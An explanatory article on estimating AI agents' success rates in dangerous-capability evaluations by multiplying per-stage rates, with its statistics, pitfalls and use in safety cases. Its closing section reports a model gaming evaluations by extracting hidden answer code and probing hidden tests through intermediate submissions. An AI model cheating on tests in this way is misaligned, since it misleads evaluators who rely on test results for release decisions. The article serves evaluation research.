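# Estimating the success rate of a long task by multiplying the success rates of its stages

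## Why evaluators split a task they cannot observe being completed

An AI agent's end-to-end success rate is the share of unaided runs, started at the beginning, that complete the whole task. When an agent almost never finishes a long task, evaluators can try to estimate this rate by splitting the task into consecutive stages. They start the agent many times at the beginning of each stage, record how often it completes that stage, and multiply the rates. For an agent that passes each of two stages one time in twenty, the result, here called the product estimate, is 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 in 400. Researchers at Google DeepMind brought the method into AI safety testing in 2024, and developers can use its results to argue that a system is too weak to be dangerous.

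### Agents and dangerous-capability evaluations

A language model by itself produces only text. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, describe an agent as a language model combined with scaffolding, software that repeatedly prompts the model and lets it interact with its surroundings. Typically the model writes a command, the scaffolding runs it on a computer and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on attempts, tokens (fragments of words), messages or time. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) calls the surrounding software a harness and counts prompts, tools, memory and control logic among its parts. A success rate therefore measures the model and the software together, and it can rise when someone rewrites only the software.

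A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system has knowledge or skills that could do serious harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the ability to aid in cyberattacks as an example. Evaluators can't let an agent cause the harm, so they give it a task that requires the same skills and count how often it succeeds.

Such tasks tend to be long, which lowers success rates. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a single mistake can derail an entire run. If a task has twenty steps and no mistake can be repaired, an agent that gets each step right 80 percent of the time finishes about one run in 87, while an agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes about one in eight. An agent that almost never succeeds today may therefore need only a modest improvement to succeed regularly, which is one reason to estimate its success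 rate rather than only report that it failed.

### How little a string of failures proves

If the end-to-end success rate is p, an evaluator needs 1/p runs on average to see one success. At a rate of 1 in 400 that means 400 runs, and the chance that all 400 fail is still (1 − 1/400)^400, or about 37 percent. An evaluator who can do only 100 runs will see no successes 78 percent of the time, and then cannot tell from those results whether the agent succeeds rarely or never.

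Failures do rule something out, though. With a true rate of p, the probability that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. With ten failures, the exact limit is 26 percent, but the rule gives 30. After a hundred failures, the limit is about 3 percent, twelve times the 1 in 400 that the evaluator may be worried about. Lowering the limit to 1 in 400 takes about 1,200 runs without a success. If each run lasts two hours, that is 2,400 hours of agent time for one task and one version of one agent.

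Drug safety researchers can study more than a thousand cases. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* planned for 1,250 patients who received the painkiller, which its investigators thought they could reach within two years. If none of those patients had developed liver trouble, the rule of three would have put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. Evaluators of AI agents rarely have two years, and the agent they are testing may be obsolete by then.

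Rarity also makes it harder to tell whether a developer has reduced a harmful behaviour, because the same number of trials without a harmful result gives weaker evidence when the behaviour is rarer. Kaur (2026) works this out for safety tests in general in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. An evaluator can feasibly exclude a rate of 1 percent at the 95 percent level, which takes 299 trials with no harmful result. Suppose the evaluator instead wants to know whether a developer has halved the rate, and runs 520 trials with no harmful result. If the original rate was 1 percent, this outcome is about fourteen times likelier under the halved rate than under the original one, which is strong evidence of the reduction. If the original rate was 1 in 1,000, the outcome is only 1.3 times likelier, which is hardly evidence at all.

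### Milestones, stages and stage trials

Splitting the task moves the counting to places where successes are common enough to count. A harmless example is setting up a Bitcoin wallet. An expert who knows how to do it writes down three milestones, each a state that someone can check:

1. The wallet software is on the computer.
2. A wallet exists.
3. The wallet has an address that can receive money.

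A stage is the part of the task between one milestone and the next. The first stage runs from the start of the task to the first milestone. Here the stages are downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating the address.

A stage trial is a run that starts at the beginning of one stage and succeeds if it reaches the next milestone. For the second stage, the evaluator gives the agent a computer that already has the wallet software on it, usually with a text record of the commands that put it there, and checks whether a wallet appears before the budget runs out. This prepared situation is called the start state. It is an expert start state if it comes from a human-written solution to the earlier stages, and a self-reached start state if it comes from a run in which the agent itself got that far. The stage rate is the share of trials at a given stage that succeed.

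In the two-stage task from the beginning, each stage has a success rate of 1 in 20. A hundred trials of each stage produce five successes per stage on average, and the chance that at least one stage produces none is about 1 percent. A hundred full runs have a 78 percent chance of producing no successes. If the stages are equally long, both approaches take about the same agent time. Splitting the task therefore lets the evaluator estimate a success rate when full runs would probably yield only failures. But nobody has observed the agent complete the task, so the estimate is only as good as the assumption that multiplying the stage rates gives the success rate of the whole task.

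### Two success rates for the same stage

That step depends on which success rate the stage trials measure. In the example below, whose counts are invented, an evaluator watches 100 runs of a two-stage task. Whenever the agent fails the first stage, the evaluator repairs the computer so that the run can still attempt the second.

| | Passes stage 2 | Fails stage 2 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes stage 1 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
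| Fails stage 1, then gets a repaired computer | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| All runs | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The marginal success rate at stage 2 is the share of all runs that pass it, whether or not they would have passed stage 1. Here that is 40 out of 100, or 40 percent. The conditional success rate is the share of runs passing stage 1 that also pass stage 2, which is 16 out of 20, or 80 percent. The agent passes stage 1 in 20 percent of runs. Multiplying that by the conditional rate gives 16 percent, which is correct because 16 of the 100 runs would have completed the task without the repairs. Multiplying it by the marginal rate gives 8 percent, half the correct figure.

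In this example, the runs that pass the first stage are better in general, perhaps because the agent happened to begin them by reading the documentation. The gap can also go the other way, because an agent that barely passes the first stage with a faulty installation may do worse afterwards than it would on a machine that an expert had set up.

The choice of start state affects which success rate a trial of the second stage estimates. A trial that starts from an expert's work uses a fresh agent that has not had to pass the first stage, so its success rate resembles the marginal rate, except that the earlier work is an expert's. Resuming a run in which the agent passed the first stage itself, with the full record of what it wrote and did, gives a rate closer to the conditional one. The two rates are equal when passing the first stage carries no information about success on the second, and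 much of the trouble with product estimates comes from assuming this without checking.

### Where the method came from

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the milestone method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They wanted to know how likely an agent was to complete tasks related to self-proliferation, such as setting up its own infrastructure or acquiring resources, and they used milestones when full runs never succeeded. The idea of reaching a rare event through a series of more likely ones is much older. Højmark and colleagues relate the method to subset simulation, which reliability engineers use to estimate small failure probabilities.

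*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes how the DeepMind team ran the agent ten times from a prepared state at the start of each milestone's stage. The team treated every possible success rate for a stage as equally likely beforehand, updated on the results, and reported an upper bound that the success rate of one complete run had a 97.5 percent probability of falling below. That probability is a degree of belief that depends on the starting assumptions, not a guarantee that the procedure will be wrong at most 2.5 percent of the time whatever the true rate is.

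One of the tasks, "Implement paper", had four stages. Both models tested, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, failed all ten unguided trials at each of the four stages. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call a record with no successful stage trials a clean sheet. The reported bound for the complete task was nevertheless below 1 in 2,700.

Forty failures can support a figure that small mostly because of the assumptions that justify multiplying the stage rates, and the forty trials do little to test those assumptions. Ten failures at a single stage are weak evidence, compatible with a success rate of about 25 percent at that stage. The small figure appears only when four such uncertain rates are multiplied as if they were independent. If the team had run only the complete task, and had treated every end-to-end success rate as equally likely beforehand, it would have needed nearly 10,000 failed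 runs to reach the same bound.

### Who relies on the estimate, and which error hurts them

Developers and outside evaluators want success-rate estimates for what the safety literature calls inability arguments. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes how a red team, people who play the adversary, lists the strategies by which an AI system or its users could cause an unacceptable outcome. The team then designs proxy tasks that any system able to carry out those strategies could also do. If the system fails these tasks even after being trained to succeed at them, the developer argues that it cannot cause the outcome in any realistic setting. Multiplying stage success rates can help determine whether a system counts as unable. An agent that succeeds once in 100,000 runs may count as unable, while one that succeeds once in 50 probably doesn't.

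*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected early safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting, to rest mostly on the system's inability to cause harm. For some dangers, that argument has already become hard to make. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing "could not rule out" that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They also write that companies and governments rely partly on capability evaluations to make highly consequential release decisions.

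In an inability argument, the dangerous error is an estimate that is too low. Suppose the true end-to-end success rate is 1 in 400, the product estimate is 1 in 4,000, and the developer tolerates anything below 1 in 1,000. The developer then releases the system without the safeguards that the true rate would have triggered. If users make 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92 percent, not the 22 percent the estimate implies. Højmark and colleagues note that even a low probability of success may be unacceptable for tasks with severe consequences. In their experiments, the estimates fell below the measured success rate on most tasks.

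If an estimate is too high, the developer wastes money and time delaying a release, restricting access or building protections against something the agent can't do. A method that always reported danger would be useless, but more testing can expose an overestimate. After a reassuringly low estimate, people have little reason to keep testing. Safety tests may already understate the danger, because, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes, the worst behaviour found in a test is only a lower bound on the worst that a model could do.

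Whether a product estimate can carry weight in an inability argument depends on the answers to several questions:

- Could the agent finish by a route that the expert did not write down, for instance through a website that creates a wallet and its address in one go?
- Are the runs that pass one stage better or worse than average at the next, and do the start states preserve that difference?
- If nobody knows how strongly success at one stage depends on success at another, which end-to-end rates remain possible?
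- Would more stages, or cuts in other places, have given a different product for the same agent?
- Does a stage trial allow more attempts or more time than an unaided run would have left at that point, and how much progress does a failure erase?
- Would the agent notice by itself that the software is installed and go on to create the wallet, with no evaluator there to end the stage?
- Does it work as well after hours of its own accumulated messages as it does at the start of a fresh trial?

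## How the stage rates are measured and multiplied

To produce a product estimate for the Bitcoin wallet task, an evaluator works through five steps.

1. Write down the milestones and a test for each, such as whether a wallet file exists on the computer. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026), which proposes a way to compare an agent's results on long tasks with its results on short ones, recommends that a stage end when the agent meets a condition of this kind, and not after a fixed number of messages or commands.
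2. Prepare a start state for each stage. A start state contains more than files. *Benchmarking the Residual* also counts the history the agent can see, any information that the earlier stages would have revealed, and the budget for the stage, and asks evaluators to settle all of this before the trials begin.
3. Run the agent N times from each start state, with the same model, prompt, tools, memory and scaffolding that it would have in a full run.
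4. Apply the test to each trial and divide the number of successes at each stage by N.
5. Multiply the resulting stage rates.

Suppose the evaluator runs 100 trials of each stage. The agent succeeds in 20 trials of downloading the software, 25 of creating a wallet and 10 of generating an address. The stage rates are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.1, and their product is 0.005, or 1 in 200. These invented figures will serve as the running example.

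The DeepMind team's Bayesian version of the fourth step gives slightly different numbers. After s successes in N trials, the mean of the updated belief is (s + 1)/(N + 2), which raises the estimate in the running example from 0.005 to about 0.0057. For a stage with ten failures and no successes, the mean is 1/12, while the plain share of successes would be zero.

Højmark and colleagues, for example, ran the agent until it submitted an answer for the first milestone, then saved the transcript and how many of its 30 messages remained. A trial counted as a success if the answer was correct and the agent had messages left. For each later stage, they ran 100 trials, each time picking a successful run from the previous stage at random, resuming it where it had stopped, and scoring the agent's next submission. The prompt, which included instructions to submit intermediate answers, was the same in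 full runs and stage trials.

### When the product is exact

Imagine that the evaluator could afford 1,000 full runs of the wallet task and simply watched them, without repairing anything.

| Stage | Runs that reach it | Runs that pass it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download the software | 1,000 | 200 | 0.2 |
| Create a wallet | 200 | 50 | 0.25 |
| Generate an address | 50 | 5 | 0.1 |

Multiplying the shares means multiplying 200/1,000 by 50/200 by 5/50. The 200s cancel, the 50s cancel, and what remains is 5/1,000, the share of runs that completed the task. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ stand for passing the three stages, and the vertical bar means "given", the same calculation in probabilities is

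P(S₁ and S₂ and S₃) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁ and S₂)

Mathematicians call this the chain rule of probability. It works for any number of stages, even if they aren't independent. If passing the first stage makes an agent more likely to pass the second, the second factor is larger, and the product is still correct.

But each factor has to be a conditional success rate, measured among runs that reached the stage on their own. The 0.25 in the table may be an average over different kinds of runs. Suppose 100 of the 200 successful downloads left a working installation, from which the agent creates a wallet half the time, and the other 100 left a faulty one, from which it never does. The total is still 50 wallets. To get the correct second factor, an evaluator needs start states with the same mix of working and faulty installations.

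A benchmark's stage rate is easy to confuse with the rate in the chain rule because the notation looks the same. *Benchmarking the Residual* defines a stage's rate as the agent's chance of passing it when starting from the benchmark's own checkpoint, with the earlier stages already completed, possibly by an expert. This rate can be used in the chain rule only if the agent does as well from the checkpoint as it does, on average, from the states it reaches itself.

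### Expert start states and self-reached ones

Expert start states let the evaluator test the third stage even if the agent has never got past the first, but they can make the product too high or too low. In the running example, an expert would presumably leave a sound installation. The agent would then create a wallet in half of the second-stage trials, and the product would be 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01, twice the true rate. If the expert instead put the software in a folder where the agent rarely looks, the second-stage rate might drop to 0.125 and the product to 0.0025, half the true rate. Running more trials from the same start state would not reveal either error.

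For an upper bound on the danger, the only error that matters is underestimating a stage's success rate. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues therefore assume that the agent succeeds from prepared states at least as often as it would in deployment, whatever happened in earlier stages. They call this the transport assumption and point out that the stage trials do not test it.

For some tasks, a constructed start state exactly matches the state a successful run would reach. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimates how often a language model gets a single step of a disk-moving puzzle right, because running the whole system for a million steps is expensive. The prompt contains the solution strategy, so the correct position before every step is known in advance, and any run without a mistake must reach it. Testing the model on a random sample of these positions therefore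 gives the per-step success rate needed to estimate the success rate of the full run. Few of the tasks that worry safety researchers allow so little variation.

The alternative is to resample. The evaluator saves the end state of every successful trial and starts each trial of the next stage from one of these states, drawn at random with repeats allowed. Statisticians call this a form of multilevel splitting. *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time* (Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock, 2021) traces the idea to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris on particles passing through nuclear shielding. Very few simulated particles got through, so the simulation copied those that had got partway and continued the copies from there.

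On a task with a single route, resampling makes the product estimate unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure equals the end-to-end success rate. Suppose a first-stage trial scores zero if it fails and, if it succeeds, scores the agent's chance of finishing the task from the state it has reached. The expected score is the end-to-end success rate, because a run completes the task by passing the first stage and then finishing from the state it reached. The average score over N trials equals the share that passed multiplied by the average chance of finishing among those that passed. The evaluator doesn't know those chances, but trials started from randomly drawn successes finish, on average, at that rate. With more stages, the same argument applies from the last stage backwards, which is how Hodgson and colleagues prove the general result. If no trial passes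 a stage, the estimate has to be zero. If the evaluator switches to an expert start state at that point instead, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

Hodgson and colleagues tried their version of the method on a problem with a known answer. A randomly moving point starts at 1 and has to reach 3¹⁸ before it hits 0, which happens about once in 387 million attempts. They set a level at every power of three, which gave the point a one in three chance of getting from each level to the next, and used 1,000 simulated paths at a time. One estimate took about 19 seconds. Every path that reaches a given level is in the same state, because the point's position describes that state completely.

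An agent's state is much harder to save than a simulator's. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026), which applies splitting to simulated networks, stores everything the simulator needs to restart. For an agent, that would include the files, the running programs, the transcript and the remaining budget. If the agent has opened an account on a real website, the evaluator can't copy that account for each restarted run.

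Resampling also works badly when there are few distinct successes to draw from. Suppose the evaluator of the wallet task runs only ten trials per stage. About 27 percent of the time, exactly one first-stage trial succeeds, and all ten second-stage trials then start from that installation. The measured second-stage rate will be around 0.5 if the installation is sound and zero if it is faulty, while the correct rate is 0.25. The evaluator needs more first-stage successes to fix this, since even a thousand second-stage trials from the same installation would not help.

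Over many repetitions these errors cancel, but an evaluator usually carries out the procedure once. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, show that even the average of many unbiased estimates can be far too low. They simulated a particle that very rarely crosses from one region to another and computed six million separate estimates of the crossing probability, each from 100 copies of the particle. In the setting with the rarest crossings, when they measured progress by closeness to the destination, the hundred largest estimates accounted for about nine-tenths of the overall average. Someone who computed only a thousand estimates would probably have missed all of those hundred and put the probability about ten times too low. The spread of the thousand estimates would not have revealed the error, because with too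 few repetitions the observed variance is also far below the real one. The problem was much milder when they measured progress by distance from the starting point.

That simulation is much more extreme than a three-stage wallet task, but it shows that an unbiased method can still give an estimate that is too low most of the time. This is a problem for an inability argument, because underestimating the success rate favors the argument's conclusion.

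### How much precision the split buys

A task with two stages, each with a success rate of 1 in 20, has an end-to-end success rate of 0.0025. An estimate from 100 full runs has a variance (the average squared distance from its mean) of 0.0025 × 0.9975/100, or about 0.000025. Multiplying two stage rates, each estimated from 100 independent trials, gives a variance of about 0.0000026, which is 9.6 times lower. The standard deviation, a measure of typical error, falls from twice the true success rate to about two-thirds of it. Matching this precision with full runs would take about 960 of them.

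This comparison treats 200 stage trials as taking the same effort as 100 full runs, which is reasonable if failing runs use their whole budget. If the evaluator stops each full run as soon as it fails a stage, 100 full runs contain only about 105 stage attempts, so the effort of 200 stage trials is enough for about 190 full runs. The advantage then shrinks to a factor of five, without counting the effort of preparing the start states.

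With N trials at each of k stages, and with p for the product of the true stage rates p₁ to pₖ, the exact variance of the product estimate is

[p₁² + p₁(1 − p₁)/N] × … × [pₖ² + pₖ(1 − pₖ)/N] − p²

This is a special case of a formula for products of independent quantities that *Explaining the behavior of joint and marginal Monte Carlo estimators* (2013) credits to Goodman (1962). Each bracket is the expected square of one measured stage rate. For the running example with 100 trials per stage, the formula gives

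0.0416 × 0.064375 × 0.0109 − 0.000025 ≈ 0.0000042

An estimate from a hundred full runs would have a variance of 0.00005, about twelve times that of the product estimate. The product estimate still has a standard deviation of 0.002, so an evaluator could easily report 0.003 or 0.007 when the true rate is 0.005. With ten trials per stage, the number the DeepMind team used, there is a 45 percent chance that at least one stage has no successes, which makes the plain product zero.

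The product estimate never has a higher variance than the same number of full runs, provided the stage estimates are independent. The proof is short. Define

f(x) = x + (1 − x)/N

Each bracket in the variance formula equals pᵢ × f(pᵢ), so the variance of the product estimate is p × f(p₁) × … × f(pₖ) − p². The variance for full runs, p(1 − p)/N, equals p × f(p) − p². It is therefore enough to show that multiplying the values of f for the separate stages never gives more than f(p). For two stages with rates x and y, expanding the terms gives

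f(xy) − f(x)f(y) = (1/N)(1 − 1/N)(1 − x)(1 − y)

None of the factors on the right can be negative, so f(x)f(y) is at most f(xy). We can extend this to three stages by treating the first two as a single stage with rate xy, and to longer tasks by repeating the step. If every stage rate is above zero, the two variances are equal only when N is 1 or when at most one stage is uncertain.

Højmark and colleagues prove a similar inequality in an appendix, but for a simpler expression, p² times the sum of (1 − pᵢ)/(N pᵢ) over all the stages. They present this expression as the variance of the product, but it is a first-order approximation. It leaves out the terms in which errors at several stages combine, so it is always too low when two or more stages are uncertain. In the running example it is too low by about 5 percent, but with ten trials at each of two stages and rates of 1 in 20, it gives about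 half the exact variance. Their conclusion still holds, because the inequality is also true for the exact formula.

Both calculations assume that the stage estimates are independent, which is true when trials begin from fixed expert start states. It is not true under resampling, because chance outcomes at the first stage determine where the second-stage trials begin. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* notes that the standard engineering approximation ignores this dependence. With the mix of sound and faulty installations described above, and 100 trials per stage, the variance of the product of the first two stage rates is about 70 percent higher under resampling than the formula gives.

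The proof's conclusion can even be false when start states are drawn at random. Suppose a quarter of the successful downloads are certain to lead to a wallet and the rest are certain not to. The download then determines whether a full run will produce a wallet, and drawing start states at random only adds noise. The estimated chance of reaching the second milestone has a variance about 16 percent higher than it would after 100 full runs. Højmark and colleagues resampled start states in their experiments, so their proof doesn't strictly cover those experiments, although cases this extreme are probably rare.

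### What the evaluator has to assume in exchange

More trials make a product estimate more precise without making it more correct. If an expert's sound installation doubles the second stage rate in the running example, a million trials per stage will put the product very close to 0.01, and the end-to-end success rate will still be 0.005. Counting successes in full runs takes longer but doesn't depend on any of the following assumptions:

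- The task has one route. The agent can finish only by passing every milestone in the expert's order, so any other way of finishing is missing from the product.
- The start states are representative. They contain the same mix of good and bad work that the agent would have produced, and they preserve whatever made some runs better than others in the first place.
- The budgets are comparable. A stage trial gets as many attempts, messages and hours as a full run would have left at that point. Højmark and colleagues enforced this for messages by carrying over the number that remained.
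- The hand-over between stages is the same. The agent gets no more help in ending one stage and starting the next than it would in a full run.

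## Solutions that do not follow the expert's stages

When an agent can finish a task in ways that the expert did not write down, its end-to-end success rate is a sum:

P(success) = P(success along the expert's route) + P(success by any other route)

Even with perfect start states, budgets and hand-overs, the product estimates only the first term, which is 0.005 in the running example. Suppose that in another 2 percent of full runs the agent finds a website that creates a wallet and an address in one step. The end-to-end success rate is then 0.025, five times the product.

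If e is the first term and b (for bypass) is the second, the true rate is 1 + b/e times the product. For an agent that succeeds half the time along the expert's route, a 2 percent bypass only raises the rate from 50 to 52 percent. But if the product is 1 in 100,000, the same bypass makes the true rate about 2,000 times higher. A small bypass therefore causes the largest relative error on tasks with very low success rates, which are the tasks evaluators use the method for.

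More stage trials don't help measure how often the agent bypasses the expert's stages, because a trial that ends at the next milestone gives the agent no chance to finish the task another way. Full runs do help, but by the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 of them without a success to exclude a bypass rate above 1 in 1,000. Those 3,000 failures already limit the whole end-to-end success rate to 1 in 1,000, so the evaluator no longer needs the product to set that limit. If the evaluator doesn't assume that the expert's route is the only one, the product is at best a lower estimate of the success rate, and an argument that the agent can't do the task requires an upper estimate.

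### Four ways around a milestone

Some tasks have parts that an agent can do in any order. In the DeepMind team's task "Build product", the milestones put registering with a recipe service before installing a web framework, but the agent could install the framework first. Højmark and colleagues also mention crosswords, and large codebases where a programmer could reasonably start with any of several problems. If a task has k such parts and the agent picks an order at random, an average of 1 in k! of its successful runs will match the expert's order, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. For example, an agent that fixes five independent bugs in random order, and fixes all five in 60 percent of its runs, would match the expert's order in 1 in 120 of those successful runs, or 0.5 percent of all runs.

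An agent can also skip a stage by guessing. In one of the tasks Højmark's team used, a stage had twelve possible answers, so an agent that had failed every earlier stage could still guess correctly one time in twelve. Suppose this is the last stage, and the agent works out the answer in 1 percent of runs and guesses at random in the rest. Its end-to-end success rate is 0.01 + 0.99/12, or about 9 percent, which is roughly nine times the estimate from multiplying the stage success rates.

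Third, the agent may use a method that the expert didn't foresee. In one problem, the agent must calculate how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run the distance from the Earth to the Moon. The team expected it to work in kilometres per hour, but it used marathons per hour. At its closest, the Moon is about 356,000 kilometres away, which takes roughly 17,000 hours at 21 kilometres per hour. The same distance is about 8,400 marathons, which also take roughly 17,000 hours at just over two hours each. A test that requires a speed in kilometres per hour would reject the second calculation, although both give the right answer.

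Finally, an agent may complete a stage without showing it, for example by forgetting to submit an intermediate result or submitting it in the wrong format. In some of the team's runs, the agent correctly guessed the output of a long program it had never run. In the wallet task, the agent might save the wallet in a folder that the evaluator's test doesn't check.

An agent that programs well could complete the wallet task without downloading any wallet software, even though the task seems to require creating a wallet before generating an address. A Bitcoin address is calculated from a secret random number, the private key, and the agent could write a short script to generate the key and calculate the address.

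### Ten tasks, graded in two ways

To find out how much these detours matter, Højmark's team chose ten tasks in which each stage depended on the one before and full runs succeeded often enough to measure the true success rate. The tasks involved typing commands, running Python code, and solving logic and mathematics problems. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o for six tasks and the older GPT-3.5 for four. For each task, they did 100 full runs and 100 trials per stage, starting each later stage from states the model had reached itself.

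They then graded the full runs in two ways. Strict grading required a correct final answer and the correct value for every milestone, in the right order. The other method required only a correct final answer. The top of the interval in the table is the DeepMind team's 97.5 percent upper bound.

| Task | Stages | Product estimate | Top of interval | Full runs, strict grading | Full runs, final answer only |
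|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 0.176 | 0.232 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 0.248 | 0.328 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 0.317 | 0.398 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Debugging program | 2 | 0.364 | 0.452 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 0.392 | 0.477 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Freon volume | 2 | 0.556 | 0.649 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 0.666 | 0.753 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
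| Food sales | 2 | 0.769 | 0.844 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Double then double | 8 | 0.952 | 0.966 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Under strict grading, the full-run rate fell outside the interval on one task, agent script. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside on seven tasks, and the estimate was too low on all seven. Marathon and Collatz are weak evidence because their rates exceed the top of the interval by less than two percentage points, well within the chance error of 100 runs. The gaps for scavenger hunt and freon volume are too large to attribute to chance error. Their product estimates were 0.39 and 0.56, while the agent gave the right final answer in 79 and 91 of 100 runs.

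Both gradings apply to the same runs, so the difference between their success rates measures b directly. On scavenger hunt, 33 of the 100 runs reached the right answer without passing every milestone in order. In this task, each puzzle leads to the next file in a trail through several folders, but an agent that can list every folder may not need to solve every puzzle. Averaged over the ten tasks, the product was 13.8 percentage points below the final-answer rate. Runs that failed strict grading despite a correct answer account for 12.1 of those points. The remaining 1.7 come from everything else, including start states and chance.

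The number of stages doesn't explain the gap between the gradings. Freon volume had two stages and a difference of 33 points, while double then double had eight stages and no difference. In double then double, the agent submits 1, doubles it, submits the result, and so on, so producing the intermediate answers is the whole task. Some of the rejected runs on other tasks may have followed the expert's route and only left out a submission. For an inability argument, they still count as the agent doing what the developer claims it can't do.

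### One success in a hundred runs

Agent script is the only one of the ten tasks on which the agent almost never succeeded, so it most resembles the tasks for which evaluators need the method. The agent has to modify a simple program, run it, and modify it again based on the output. Strict grading accepts only the expert's route, so other routes can't explain why the estimate failed under strict grading.

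The start states can probably explain the gap between the estimate and the full runs. Only seven of the 100 first-stage trials succeeded, all with solutions that seemed poor, and every second-stage trial began from one of those solutions. The resulting estimate for the whole task was 0.1 percent, while the agent succeeded in 1 percent of full runs. When the team repeated the second stage from an expert start state, the estimate rose to 4.3 percent. Since about 7 percent of trials passed the first stage, these estimates imply that the agent almost never passed the second stage from its own work but did so more than half the time from the expert's.

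The team treated the 1 percent as the true rate, but it rests on one success. If the true rate were 0.3 percent, the top of the interval, 100 runs would still produce at least one success 26 percent of the time. If it were 4.3 percent, they would produce one or none about 7 percent of the time, so the full runs don't clearly rule out either figure. The comparison does show that changing the start state alone can change an estimate by a factor of about 40. The final-answer grading is firmer evidence of an underestimate, because three successes in 100 runs would occur less than 1 percent of the time at a true rate of 0.3 percent.

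The ten tasks were also used to test the DeepMind team's fallback for stages at which the agent never succeeded. Before each action, the agent writes several candidate messages, and software sorts them by the probability the model assigns them. An expert then picks the first one that makes progress. If it is number i on the list, the evaluator gives the step a probability of 1/(i × (i + 1)), then multiplies the probabilities of all the steps.

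The fallback does much worse than multiplying stage rates. When the expert picks the first candidate, the step counts as only 1/2, even if nearly every candidate would have made progress. On double then double, which the agent completed in 96 of 100 runs, the fallback gave an estimate of 0.4 percent, the same as eight first choices in a row (1/2⁸). For freon volume it gave 0.2 percent, against a final-answer rate of 91 percent. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the fixed weights, which do not depend on how many of the other candidates would also have worked.

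As a last resort, the DeepMind team multiplied the probabilities the model assigned to each token of the expert's solution. That figure excludes every solution that differs from the expert's by even one word.

### Longer tasks and stronger agents

The agent succeeded at least 20 percent of the time on nine of the ten tasks under strict grading, so those tasks don't need a product estimate. The tasks were also short, limited to 30 messages, and the models are old. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, describes a programming task that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 finished in 14 hours and that the benchmark's developers think would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. Experiments on puzzles with a few intermediate answers cannot show how often an agent would leave the expert's route in a project of that size.

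Detours may be more common in such projects. Højmark's team chose tasks that suited the milestone method and instructed the agent to submit the intermediate answers, which probably kept it closer to the expert's route. A larger project usually offers more choices, and a stronger agent can use more methods. On the other hand, guessing should matter less in realistic tasks, because an agent can guess a short answer but can't produce a working server that way. The other three kinds of detour would remain.

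*Imaging-101* (2026), a newer benchmark on which agents write code to reconstruct images from scientific measurements, allows a rough comparison. It has separate tests for planning the method and for writing the individual functions. Claude-4.6-Opus solved 17 of the 57 tasks (29.8 percent). It passed both tests on only seven tasks and solved five of those. It also solved three of the 22 tasks on which it failed both tests. In total, 12 of its 17 solutions were to tasks on which it had failed at least one of the separate tests.

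The published percentages imply a correct plan on 29 tasks and correct functions on 13. Multiplying those two shares gives 12 percent, less than half the measured success rate. This isn't a true product estimate, because the shares are calculated across different tasks, not repeated trials of one task. *Imaging-101* also attributes the recoveries to reflection, in which the system reviews and revises its work, so the agent may have ended up with a correct plan. Still, assuming that a solution requires passing both tests would have missed most of the agent's successes.

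Other results seem to point the opposite way. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that agents that get most individual tool calls right often fail the whole task. Multiplication largely predicts this, since small chances of error compound over many calls. The product would be too high only if the whole-task success rate were lower still. The review does describe such a decline on long tasks, where the chance of an error-free run falls faster than a constant error rate would predict. That decline could offset the effect of a bypass, so an estimate could be close to the truth even though both errors were large.

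### Whether a shortcut counts as success

The size of b also depends on which solutions the evaluator accepts. METR (2026), which tests the capabilities of AI systems, had to decide which solutions to accept when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It was trying to measure the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffolding.

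METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another case, it used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR's standard practice is to count cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95 percent interval, 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

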